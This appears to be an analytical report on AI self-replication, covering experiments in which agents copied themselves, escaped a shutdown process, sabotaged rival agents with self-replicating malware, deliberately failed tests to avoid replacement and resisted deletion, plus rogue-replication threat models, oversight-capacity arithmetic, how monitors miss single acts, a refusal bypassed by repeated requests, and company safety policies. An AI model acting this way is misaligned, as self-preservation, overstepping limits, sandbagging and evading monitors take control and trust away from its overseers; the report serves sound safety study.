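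In an early example from 2024, Meinke and colleagues tested AI agents that had a goal to pursue, access to another server, and information that they were about to be shut down and replaced. Some of the agents copied what appeared to be their own model to that server.

The set-up gave the agents both a motive and an opportunity to copy themselves. But copying was not a normal part of their work, and it went against the developer's evident wish to replace them. The experiment showed that a model could arrive at self-copying unasked, but not how often this would happen in ordinary use.

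### Copying to keep a service running

*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, reports the largest set of experiments on unrequested copying. The researchers tested 21 model variants, ten times each, in two situations. The agents worked in Kubernetes, widely used software that runs programs across a group of machines and can change how many copies of a program are running with one command. A new copy included the weights for open-weight models, but only the agent's program and settings for hosted models.

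In one test, the agent was part of an online service that was responding too slowly. The researchers told it to bring the load back to a healthy level and did not mention copying. Eighteen of the 21 variants made at least one copy.

This is weak evidence of a wish to replicate, because adding instances is the standard way to relieve an overloaded service. The researchers counted the task as complete only if the agent reached at least three instances and the load recovered. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which first reported the test that July, shows that the agents also received an operating manual for the system.

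Zhang, Yu and colleagues therefore also looked at excess copying. Their main finding is that over half of the agents showed a marked tendency towards uncontrolled replication, meaning that they made more copies than the task required. In the overload test, 14 of the 21 variants did this at least once. Qwen2.5-72B, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 all copied themselves in every run, but of the three only Qwen2.5-72B made excess copies, and it did so every time. The agents had no stated limit on copies, so the difference is better evidence of how carefully each model worked than of whether it would break a rule.

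Some of the excess came from mistakes. In one run, Qwen3-8B picked the wrong service and raised that service's number of instances to five and then ten, which did not reduce the model's own load.

The researchers then repeated the overload test with four models and added a rule against consuming or interfering with any of the cluster's resources. In another version, they also warned the agent that they would shut it down and replace it if it failed. The table shows the number of runs, out of ten, in which the agent copied itself.

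| Model | No rule | Resource use forbidden | Forbidden, with a threat of replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen3-32B, without step-by-step reasoning | 10 | 9 | 9 |

This is the study's best evidence of copying against instructions. Zhang, Yu and colleagues write that the Claude models stopped replicating, but their own results show that Sonnet 4 kept doing so in every run. However, the rule was confusing. It didn't mention copying, and an agent could hardly fix the overload without using more resources, so it had to disregard either the rule or the task.

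The results provide little evidence that a threat makes agents more willing to break rules. Zhang, Yu and colleagues highlight that o4-mini copied itself more often after the threat, but the increase was one extra run in ten, which could easily be chance. The other three models showed no increase.

### A process that kept shutting instances down

In the other main test, an automatic process gradually shut down the agent's service. The researchers told the agent to keep the service available, warned that the system might remove instances because resources were scarce, and told it to respond if the number of instances fell. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) republished the results. Other parts of that report cover newer models, but this part uses the same 2025 results, so the three publications describe one set of experiments.

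Again, 18 of the 21 variants made at least one copy, and 11 made more than they needed. Seven managed at least once to set up a separate group of instances that the shutdown process did not affect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in seven of its ten runs, the most of any variant.

The test invited this even more directly than the overload test, because the researchers defined a successful "escape" as completing the task. Restarting lost instances is routine, but moving a service out of reach of a process that is reclaiming resources normally requires permission. The agents had reason to suspect someone wanted fewer instances, but nobody had forbidden them to make more.

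Claude 3.7 Sonnet never made excess copies in the overload test but did so in seven of ten runs here. Zhang, Yu and colleagues conclude that a threat to a model's core objective can lead it to replicate aggressively. But judging by the logs, at least some of the excess copying seems to have happened simply because Claude misjudged whether the job was finished. In one run, it set up a working replacement, checked the original service, found that it was still shrinking, and created a second replacement.

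### Self-replicating code in a conflict

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes behaviour by Claude models that their task did not require. Anthropic had three instances of the same model rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. Each instance started with no information that the others existed. The researchers ran 120 trials for each model, each lasting up to four hours.

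Soon, every model tested was treating the other agents' changes as deliberate obstruction and sabotaging those agents. Agents disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and deployed self-replicating malware. Some disguised their code as another agent's work.

The set-up made conflict almost inevitable, but nobody asked for sabotage, and rewriting a program doesn't require self-replicating code. Anthropic doesn't describe an explicit rule against it, but some agents recognised that their conduct was questionable. One instance of Claude Opus 4.8 later wrote, "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon", referring to a hidden background program.

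The study shows that an agent may choose self-replicating code as a weapon, but not that it tries to copy itself, because the malware was copied and the models were not. Outcomes varied greatly between models. Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its trials, while most trials with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking out the others or with no settlement.

### Obedience, role-play and self-interest

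One objection to these experiments is that they measure obedience. An agent told to keep a service running, and given an easy way to start more instances, may copy itself because more copies help keep the service running. Another objection is that the models are playing a role. They have learned from many stories in which an AI fights to survive, and a threat of deletion may prompt them to continue such a story.

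Some of the best evidence on both points comes from Zhang, Li and colleagues, who ran 6,944 trials across 142 scenarios and 15 models. In each trial, a simulated person left the agent to make a decision about itself, such as whether to accept deletion or hand over to a replacement. Agents acted to prevent, delay or reverse the unwelcome outcome in 26.4% of trials. The rate ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

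The 26.4% figure counts many actions besides copying, so it is not a rate of self-replication. The scenarios also combined several pressures, such as permanent deletion and a lack of human review, so the figure is a poor guide to everyday use. Two results are still relevant to copying. Agents resisted most often, in 69% of trials, when asked to give up access or computing power. When agents resisted an order to shut down a related agent, such as another instance of the same model, they intervened directly in 70% of those cases.

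Pairs of nearly identical scenarios help to separate the agents' motives. Agents deliberately failed a knowledge test in 24% of trials when a high score would lead to their replacement and the deletion of their weights, but in only 5% when the score had no such consequence, which looks like self-interest. In another pair, a coding agent resisted uninstalling itself and deleting its memory in 10% of trials, but in 54% when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes, so in that scenario it seems mainly to have been protecting the clinic.

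Role-play is harder to rule out. When the researchers told agents that the situation was a test, the rate of self-preservation fell only from 68% to 60%. This suggests that belief in a real danger was not the agents' only reason for resisting, but one would expect the same result from a model acting out a familiar story.

Zhang, Li and colleagues reply that an agent playing a character with a survival instinct can still do real harm if it has tools. An unwanted copy uses the same chips and costs the same amount whether the agent made it out of self-interest, obedience or confusion.

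This is right about the damage, but the motive still matters for predicting when agents will copy themselves. Agents seem to do so rarely outside tests designed to provoke it. Air and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even as the models became much better at replication. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, an August 2026 review, found no confirmed cases outside research settings. Neither finding rules out a rare tendency. If an agent never copied itself in 1,000 independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 attempts in a million similar jobs.

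The motive also affects what would prevent the behaviour. When Zhang, Li and colleagues replaced permanent deletion with a restricted mode, the share of trials in which agents resisted and cited their own fate fell from 10% to 3%. The share in which they resisted and cited the task stayed at 12%, but it roughly halved when the work was less likely to fail without the agent. The coding agent with the clinic's notes would probably have been easier to uninstall if somebody had backed up the notes first.

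## How uncontrolled copies could spread, and what limits them

A company can usually find and delete an unrequested copy on its own servers. Uncontrolled proliferation begins when copies run where no responsible person or organisation can count or stop them. METR calls the ability to spread this way rogue replication, which resembles autonomous replication and adaptation but also includes evading shutdown. METR treats rogue replication as one of two main precursors to an AI takeover, the other being AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast.

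### From one loose copy to a population

For copies to spread out of control, four things have to happen:

1. A copy gets loose. Someone releases an agent on purpose or by carelessness, a thief takes a company's weights, or a model sends its own weights to an outside server.
2. The copy finds computing power, by renting it, breaking into a machine or using a stolen key for a hosted model.
3. The copies multiply faster than they disappear.
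4. The population survives once people start trying to remove it.

Tests have shown agents installing copies on machines that researchers had prepared. Nobody has shown a population surviving a serious attempt to remove it.

In late 2025, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and judged rogue replication very unlikely within six months. The model had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a human expert about 2 hours 40 minutes. A deliberately aggressive extrapolation put that figure at about 13 and a half hours by April 2026, which METR thought was too low for rogue replication. One of METR's examples of a task that takes an expert more than 20 hours was setting up inference that keeps working when hardware fails, which copies on unreliable machines would need. Hiding from the police and fraud investigators would require even more reliability.

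Six months later, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) was less reassuring. It covers March to June and describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. By then, agents could complete some software projects that take experts days or weeks. METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", running without human knowledge or permission, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

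The agents were still much weaker at stealth, strategic judgement and predicting what an opponent would do. A population of copies under attack would depend on these skills, so judging by improvements in ordinary software work may overstate progress towards rogue replication.

OpenAI's investigation of a July 2026 incident, summarised in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), found that agents in an internal security test had cooperated without authorisation, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face's systems. The incident is evidence that agents can leave their intended environment and work together, but not that they could have survived outside it.

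### When additions outpace losses

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, adapt a standard model of animal populations to AI agents. Suppose each of N agents tries to add more agents and succeeds with probability q. A success adds κ agents on average, and a fraction μ of the existing agents disappears in the time an attempt takes. The population then gains κqN agents and loses μN, so it grows only if

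q > μ/κ.

If each success adds one agent and 10% of agents disappear during each round of attempts, the population grows only if the success rate is above 10%. According to Clark, in *Import AI 467*, the computer worm built by University of Toronto researchers and their colleagues identified weaknesses on its test network about 80% of the time, exploited those about 53% of the time and then copied itself 88% of the time, for an overall success rate of about 37%. At that rate, defenders would have to remove more than 37% of the copies per round to shrink the population. But the researchers had given the worm ready-made tools for each stage, and real networks may be much harder to enter.

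Whether agents spread can depend on how many of them cooperate. Suppose all the agents are equally capable, but ten working together succeed 5% of the time, while a hundred, sharing what they discover, succeed 20% of the time. If both groups lose 10% of their agents each round, the group of ten shrinks by 5% a round and the group of a hundred grows by 10%. Ecologists call this pattern, in which small populations shrink and larger ones grow, a strong Allee effect. A safety test on a few agents could therefore be falsely reassuring about many.

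Crawley and Tanaka call their model a toy theory, and no one has measured its quantities for real AI populations. The model also assumes that agents disappear at the same rate regardless of how many there are. A large group may attract more attention, which would offset some of the benefit of cooperation.

### What the cost of training prevents

High training costs limit who can make a strong model, but not who can run one whose weights are public or stolen. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) estimates that a frontier training run costs roughly $1.5 billion in 2026. It estimates that bringing an open-weight model up to the previous frontier costs about a fortieth of that, but someone who only wants to run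 the resulting model doesn't have to pay for either.

The cost of training delays proliferation only until somebody publishes a model of similar ability. Smaller models also keep reaching the level of last year's large ones as training methods improve. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) have both measured this delay.

| What the models are compared on | How far behind the leading closed models | Source |
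|---|---|---|
| General ability, open-weight models of any size | 4 months on average since January 2026 | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
| Hacking and related skills | 4–7 months | AISI, July 2026 |
| Hacking and related skills | 6–7 months | Epoch AI, October 2026 |
| General ability, models that fit on one gaming graphics card | 6–12 months | Epoch AI, August 2025 |

The graphics card in the last row costs under $2,500. Epoch AI warns that developers often tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the real delay may be somewhat longer.

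AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also reports that the delay was 6–10 months through most of 2025. The delay may not keep shrinking, because two closed models improved sharply at hacking in April 2026 and open-weight models had not caught up by the summer. Aspen Digital reports that a joint British and American test placed Kimi K3 above the earlier GLM-5.2 but significantly below the newest closed models.

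Even so, a delay of a few months is short compared with the pace of the replication tests. Claude Opus 4.6 installed working copies more often than any other model in the Palisade tests. Four months after its release, GLM-5.2 matched it on AISI's shorter hacking tasks. GLM-5.2 might not match it at replication, because most of the difficulty there lay in moving and setting up the weights.

Running an attack has also become cheap. AISI estimates that a long attempt to break into a simulated company network, using 100 million tokens, costs about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a hacking task, but AISI got it to comply by repeating the request a few times.

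### Chips, traffic and competition

The supply of machines that can run the copies limits how many there can be. Most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, according to Barnett, and their operators have good reason to notice unexplained use. The best open-weight models can run on the fewest machines. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for its Kimi K3 model, although a test described earlier ran it on eight powerful ones. The Toronto worm used a model that fits on one chip with 80 GB of memory. Many more machines can run a model of that size, but nearly all phones and home computers still can't.

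Avoiding detection also slows the spread of copies. Weights files are large enough that transferring them can attract attention. A copy could hide the transfer by using only 5% of the connection, but a file that normally takes an hour to send would then take 20 hours. A copy could also work only at night, when the machine's owner is less likely to notice, but it would lose much of its working time.

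A program on a weaker machine could avoid transferring the model by sending its requests to one running elsewhere, but this would produce steady network traffic. Running the model locally on cheap hardware can be extremely slow, as it was on the TV boxes in Anthropic's experiment.

Software updates reduce the number of machines that a copy can enter, though they don't necessarily remove a copy that is already inside. They can also help attackers, because a published fix shows where the flaw was. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the updates, at about $1,000 per release. Devices that nobody updates stay vulnerable much longer, but many of them are too weak to run a useful model.

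Copies would also compete with criminals who already hijack computers to mine cryptocurrency and want the same powerful chips. Malware often removes rival programs from a machine it has taken over, so an AI worm could lose machines to criminals as well as to the machines' owners.

### Why early growth does not predict the final number

Crawley and Tanaka's equation leaves out scarcity, though they note that κ could fall as the population grows. If it falls steadily as free machines run out, the population follows a logistic curve:

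dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K).

Here r is the early growth rate and K is the number of copies at which growth stops. While N is small compared with K, the bracket is close to 1 and the population doubles at regular intervals. As N approaches K, the bracket approaches zero.

The table shows two hypothetical populations that both start with 100 copies and at first double about every ten days. One has a ceiling of 5,000 copies, the other 5 million.

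| Day | Ceiling of 5,000 | Ceiling of 5 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 377 | 400 |
| 50 | 1,975 | 3,198 |
| 100 | 4,772 | 100,000 |
| 200 | 5,000 | 4.8 million |

After 20 days the populations differ by only 6%, which nobody could detect by counting hidden copies. They end up a thousandfold apart.

The ceiling also depends on how quickly people remove copies, so a defence that looks too slow to stop the early growth may still keep the final number small. Suppose there are 10,000 suitable machines, and each copy would add 0.2 copies a day if every machine were free. If people remove 10% of the copies each day, the population settles at 5,000, because half the machines are then taken and the daily growth rate has fallen to 10%, which matches the removals. Removing 15% a day lowers the ceiling to 2,500, and removing 20% eliminates the population.

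Forecasts of rogue populations therefore depend heavily on the maximum size that forecasters assume. *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional scenario that branches off from *AI 2027*, has about 100,000 rogue copies running by November 2026 and around a million in early 2027, most of them earning money. By early December 2026 there was no public sign of anything on that scale.

### Shutting copies down

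How hard it is to stop a copy depends mostly on who controls the computer that runs its model.

| Where the model runs | Who can stop the copy | What makes this difficult |
|---|---|---|
| On a model provider's machines | The provider, by closing the account | The copy may hold keys to other accounts or providers |
| On rented servers | The hosting company, by ending the rental | The account looks like an ordinary customer's, and other copies may rent from companies abroad |
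| On hijacked machines | Each machine's owner, or police who gain control of the network | Owners may not know about the copy, and there may be thousands of them |

A population of copies could use all three routes, so closing one might leave the others open. Air and colleagues warn that once an agent starts replicating outside the machines it was launched on, "there is no single off switch".

The closest precedent is Gameover Zeus, a network of hijacked computers that criminals used to steal banking details. It had between 500,000 and a million machines, which passed instructions to one another instead of relying on a central server. In 2014, the FBI and police forces in other countries redirected the machines' communications to servers under government control. This cut the criminals off from the network, even though many owners hadn't yet removed the malware from their computers. A new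 version appeared within weeks.

The Gameover Zeus case shows that a network without a centre can still be vulnerable if its machines depend on messages from one another. A Gameover Zeus machine that received no orders was largely harmless. An AI worm might depend on messages much less, because a copy with its own weights and harness could keep choosing targets without them. It would be harder to hide than ordinary malware, though, because it needs a powerful chip and uses it heavily, while ordinary malware can hide on almost any computer.

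A partial clean-up might leave the copies that are hardest to find. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that copies which evade detection or earn money more efficiently would replace the rest, perhaps until people could no longer regain control. For this to happen, copies must differ in ways they can pass on to new copies, such as edits to their instruction files.

If ordinary methods of stopping uncontrolled copies failed, only drastic ones would remain. Barnett cites a RAND report that considers shutting down the global internet, or using high-altitude electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics on the ground. The pulses might not disable every data centre, because some have shielding. Either measure would also do immense harm, which only a very dangerous population of AI systems could justify. Barnett accepts that some self-replicating systems might spread widely without being capable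 of large-scale damage.

### Securing weights and checking customers

Preventing a model from escaping is much easier than recovering it. For a closed model, prevention starts with protecting the weights, including the many copies that training normally leaves on different machines. Barnett adds that nobody has a reliable way to prove that every copy of a model is gone, so a company could never be sure it had undone a theft. Stricter security slows research because fewer employees can work directly with the weights and each transfer needs more checks. It also doesn't help with models that are already public.

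Computing providers can make it harder for an uncontrolled copy to find somewhere to run by checking their customers' identities. These checks have been an obstacle for AI agents in tests, though a capable agent might still get past them. In the fictional scenario of the Rogue Replication Timeline, copies steal identities, hack the checks, or pay and persuade people to rent servers for them. One cloud provider's staff discover a rogue copy of a secret model and, instead of reporting it, extract its weights and sell access to them. The episode illustrates a real weakness, since a dishonest provider may profit from a customer it ought to report.

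Checks also burden honest customers, who have to hand over documents and may wait for approval. Some people have no documents that a foreign provider will accept. Copies on hijacked machines avoid the checks.

Barnett would go further and have governments limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers, who would rent computing from large data centres instead. New chips would also work only if they reported their location. These measures would make hidden clusters easier to find, but would take away much of the privacy and independence that people gain by owning their hardware.

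Organisations that deploy agents can set limits of their own. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends capping the number of agents and their total spending. A spending cap stops an agent that pays with its owner's money, but not one that earns its own income or runs on a stolen chip.

### Whether to release the weights

Publishing a model's weights removes the need to steal them, and the developer cannot undo the release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that websites such as Hugging Face can still take a model down, which hinders many casual users.

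Open release has substantial benefits. People can run the model without sending private data to a provider, adapt it to their work and rely on it not to change or disappear. Researchers can study its internals, including for some safety research. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) links open AI tools to a surge of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America, though it finds little direct evidence yet of wider economic effects.

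Open models can also help defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, it first tried commercial hosted models, but they refused to analyse the attack because the material contained real attack commands. The team then used GLM-5.2 on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. This is one incident, and better emergency access to hosted models might also have solved the problem.

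Commey's model of release decisions assumes that withholding an AI model delays only those who cannot get something similar elsewhere. In its baseline, well-resourced attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute, and ordinary defenders take about 1.43 years. After one year, 61% of these attackers and 50% of these defenders would have a substitute even if the AI model were withheld. Publishing it at the start would therefore raise access at the one-year mark by 39 percentage points for the attackers and 50 for the defenders.

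Small-time attackers with no other source would gain almost the full 100 points, which weakens the apparent case for release. The figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured how long either group takes. Depending on the values chosen, any of the four policies Commey compares can come out best, from keeping a model hosted to releasing it with minimal restrictions.

One of the four is to give selected defenders the model first and publish it later. The head start helps only if they finish their protective work before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If that work takes six months on average, and attackers are as fast as in the baseline, a six-month head start succeeds about 52% of the time and a one-year head start about 64%. Everyone else has to wait longer for the model. The gain against self-spreading copies could outlast the head start, because each flaw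 that defenders fix in time leaves the copies with fewer machines to enter.

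## How cost and incentives affect oversight inside organisations

AI companies make a few decisions a year about large training runs and a great many about instances. A large run costs enough that senior people hear about it before it starts. But an engineer, or an agent that manages servers, can start another instance for less than a cent.

Company procedures mostly apply to expensive decisions. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. The chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether the report justifies going ahead, then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the directors. The reports also cover internal models if Anthropic uses them for large-scale, fully autonomous research. But the process applies to models,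 and nobody is responsible under it for approving individual instances.

The hypothetical self-funding population described earlier doubled every 17 days, so it would grow about 40-fold between two reports issued three months apart.

### How much a person can read

A company could try to make up for this by having people check what its instances do. If N instances each take a actions a day, and one reviewer can check r actions a day, the company needs

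N × a / r reviewers.

Suppose an agent takes one action a minute, day and night, or 1,440 a day. This is a modest pace, since writing a typical 150-token reply takes about three seconds. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each action and reads for six hours a day can review 720 actions.

| Instances | Actions a day | Reviewers to check everything | Reviewers to check 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,440 | 2 | Less than one |
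| 64 (as in the Bun project) | 92,160 | 128 | 1–2 |
| 3,000 | 4.3 million | 6,000 | 60 |

Two reviewers for one instance, at $300 a day each, would cost $600 a day, about nine times the rent of its chip. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on a reply has time to read only the reply. The text an agent works from averages about 27,000 tokens, which would take a person more than an hour to read.

Checking a random 1% of an agent's actions is affordable, but it detects repeated misbehaviour much more reliably than a single act. The chance of catching an agent at least once is 63% if it does something wrong 100 times, but only 1% if it does so once. These checks could therefore miss an agent starting an unwanted copy, which may take only one command.

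It makes more sense to have people approve only certain actions, such as starting an instance, renting a server or opening a weights file. If each of the 3,000 instances asked to start another once a week, the company would receive about 430 requests a day. A team of twelve could handle these at ten minutes per request. But the number of requests would grow with the number of instances, and people who approve hundreds of routine requests may stop reading them closely.

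### What automated review solves and leaves open

Software can read all the text an organisation wants to monitor. In 2024, Anthropic described a layered design in which a small, cheap model scans everything and passes anything suspicious to a stronger model, and people handle the hard cases. Since version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic has also aimed to collect logs of all its critical development work and have AI search them for signs of trouble from both employees and models.

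After the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI expanded this kind of monitoring, using automated systems to check its models' reasoning and use of tools during training. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports OpenAI's figure for the computing this takes, about 20% on top of the monitored work. The article calls this a fifth of a computing cluster, but it would be a sixth even if OpenAI monitored everything the cluster ran. For a chip that rents for $66 a day, the extra 20% costs about $13 a day, far less than two human reviewers.

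People still have to review the alerts. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags one action in a thousand. The 3,000 instances would then produce about 4,300 false alarms a day, and at ten minutes each, clearing them would take 120 people. Lowering the error rate to one in 10,000 would reduce this to 12 people. If one action in a million were dangerous, there would be about four dangerous actions a day, and at the higher error rate reviewers would have to find them among the 4,300 false alarms.

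To allow for slow reviewers, OpenAI halts any process that causes an alert if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a sensible default because it stops the process when staff are unsure. But 30 minutes is long enough to start many instances on machines that already hold the weights, or to send a 54 GB file over a fast connection. Halting the original process would not stop a copy it had already made, so the company would also need a record of what each process had started.

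Automated review also depends on how strong the monitor is relative to the agent. METR found this when it gave agents a second task alongside an ordinary one and had another model look for signs of the second task. A company can use its strongest model to monitor its weaker ones, but it has no stronger model to monitor that one. Using another instance of the same model may not help much, as Anthropic's experience with its AI-run shop suggests.

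The evidence may become less reliable as AI does more of the research. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems might eventually do much of the research behind the company's risk assessments, and might be able to manipulate it. Analysts would then have to consider whether key evidence was false.

### The pressure to deploy

Developers also have financial reasons to limit scrutiny of their models. A company that has spent a billion dollars on a model has investors who expect a return, and each additional paying customer spreads that cost further. The decision to release the model should take into account future income but not the money already spent, which is gone either way. A delay can quickly reduce that income. Open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by about four months in early 2026, so a company that held back a new model for two months could lose half its lead.

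Evidence that investors have pushed a company into a particular release is hard to find, but there is better evidence that expensive safeguards can discourage a company from admitting that it needs them. Anthropic's earlier policies required expensive new protections, or a pause, once a model crossed certain thresholds. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, report that the company justified rewriting the policy partly on the grounds that these requirements gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold.

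In February 2026, just before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than it liked. This does not show that money influenced the decision, and Anthropic published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. But an incentive to find that a model is below the threshold can most easily affect the decision when the tests no longer give a clear answer.

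Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy removed the commitment to pause. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It still commits to delaying a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors can make such an argument, it commits to matching their safety measures. In other situations, Anthropic can choose whether to pause.

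Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, think the competitive problem is real and prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They also think that dropping the promise makes an unacceptably risky release more likely, because breaking it would have brought public criticism and perhaps regulation. Both points seem right, because a commitment that competition would force a company to abandon offers little protection, but even an unreliable promise gives outsiders a standard by which to judge the company.

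### When the price of a run helps people say no

The cost of training can also help oversight. A large training run has a start date, a budget and a list of people who must approve it, so managers have an obvious point at which to refuse.

In August 2026, OpenAI slowed development of a model called Astra because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. The company also told the US administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold while the company used smaller runs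 to test the models' behaviour and the new safeguards.

This is good evidence that a company under strong commercial pressure can stop its most expensive work. OpenAI said it had "incurred great cost" in making the changes. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports outside estimates of $4–15 million for the computing used to investigate the break-in. But the pause followed an embarrassing public incident, and a company might be less willing to stop because of a warning that only its own staff had seen. The pause was also temporary, as OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra on the market by November.

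Anthropic, by contrast, concluded that month that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

OpenAI's pause also shows the limits of controlling training runs. The company paused its next large run because existing agents had broken out of a security test. Work on customer products continued throughout.

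Governments can use the size of a training run in the same way, by applying rules above a certain number of FLOP. But such a threshold covers only the compute used to train a model, so running a million copies of a model trained just below it would not trigger the rules.

### Replication in company safety policies

The replication trigger that Anthropic later weakened and then dropped first appeared in the original version of its policy, Anthropic (2023). That version borrowed the idea of numbered safety levels from laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A model would reach the third level, ASL-3, if it greatly increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of "autonomous replication in the lab". The test for replication was a 50% overall success rate on a set of tasks, with nobody trying to stop the model.

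Anthropic could still have released the model if the model had reached ASL-3, but it would have had to protect the weights against theft by criminals and other non-state attackers, and have experts try to misuse the model before release. Anthropic promised to pause if it could not do this in time.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) replaced this test with a checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. If a model reached it, Anthropic would do more testing and prepare safeguards faster. The policy mentions replication only as one of the abilities that the checkpoint might give warning of.

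Anthropic explained that it had adopted the original trigger so that some threshold would be in place while it learned more about the threats. It now believed that replication at the level first considered did not require ASL-3. A commenter on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a forum post, complained that the company had not explained its reasoning. That is a little unfair, since Anthropic gave a brief reason in its list of changes, but it did not say what it had learned about replication to change its mind.

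Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which dropped replication, has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems with access to sensitive assets, and the automation of research. Version 3.4, from July 2026, keeps the same list with some rewording. A model that secretly copied itself inside the company might still come under the sabotage category, but only if the copying could plausibly lead to a much higher risk of catastrophe.

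The change has probably made little difference to Anthropic's security so far, because the company already maintains the ASL-3 protections that a replication trigger would have required. It does so because of the risk from chemical and biological weapons. The greater loss is that the policy no longer sets a replication score at which the company must act.

OpenAI reclassified replication as a "research category" in April 2025. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines these categories as areas that could cause severe harm but do not yet meet the company's criteria for formal tracking. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, an ability meets those criteria only if its danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible.

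Readers disagreed about whether this change gave replication more or less priority. Fortune (2025) reported that some experts praised the stronger emphasis on replication, presumably because it now had its own category. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, strongly disliked the change and wanted the ability tracked at the top level, because RepliBench results published the same week suggested that models were close to being able to replicate. His view fits the practical effect better, since a category without a threshold cannot delay a release.

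Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, included a threshold for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run copies of itself on rented hardware. The February 2025 version replaced it with levels for a model's ability to reason in ways that could undermine human control.

The three companies therefore moved in the same direction, and there is a reasonable case for doing so. Replication harms people mainly by multiplying whatever else a system does, so it doesn't fit naturally into a policy organised by type of harm. A thousand copies of a harmless program mainly cost money to run. But the number of copies affects how much damage a dangerous system can do and how hard it is to stop, and a policy that assesses one model at a time can miss this. The timing is also awkward, because the companies dropped the thresholds before the tests in which models broke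 into other machines and installed working copies.

Something close to replication has since reappeared in documents written to comply with the law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with Californian and European rules, has three tiers for loss of control. One example of the highest tier is a model that can "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory, so it is unclear how it would decide that a model had reached the highest one.

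According to the same document, OpenAI requires more than one person to approve access to unreleased weights and keeps detailed logs. Anthropic planned a similar system in 2024, with temporary access instead of standing permission. These measures make it harder for an employee or an agent to copy the weights elsewhere, but they do not limit new instances on machines that already have them.

### Letting outsiders look

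METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) found that agents inside four leading AI companies could plausibly start small unauthorised deployments. To produce this kind of evidence, METR needed access that outsiders rarely get, including to the models' unedited reasoning and to private information about how each company monitored its agents.

METR acknowledges that any of the four companies could have left without the public knowing, at any point before it approved the release of its private information. The companies could also redact details, and METR noted a redaction only when it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR left out some unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor important to the assessment, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies. The companies had no right to approve the final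 report, which METR considers an improvement on earlier agreements.

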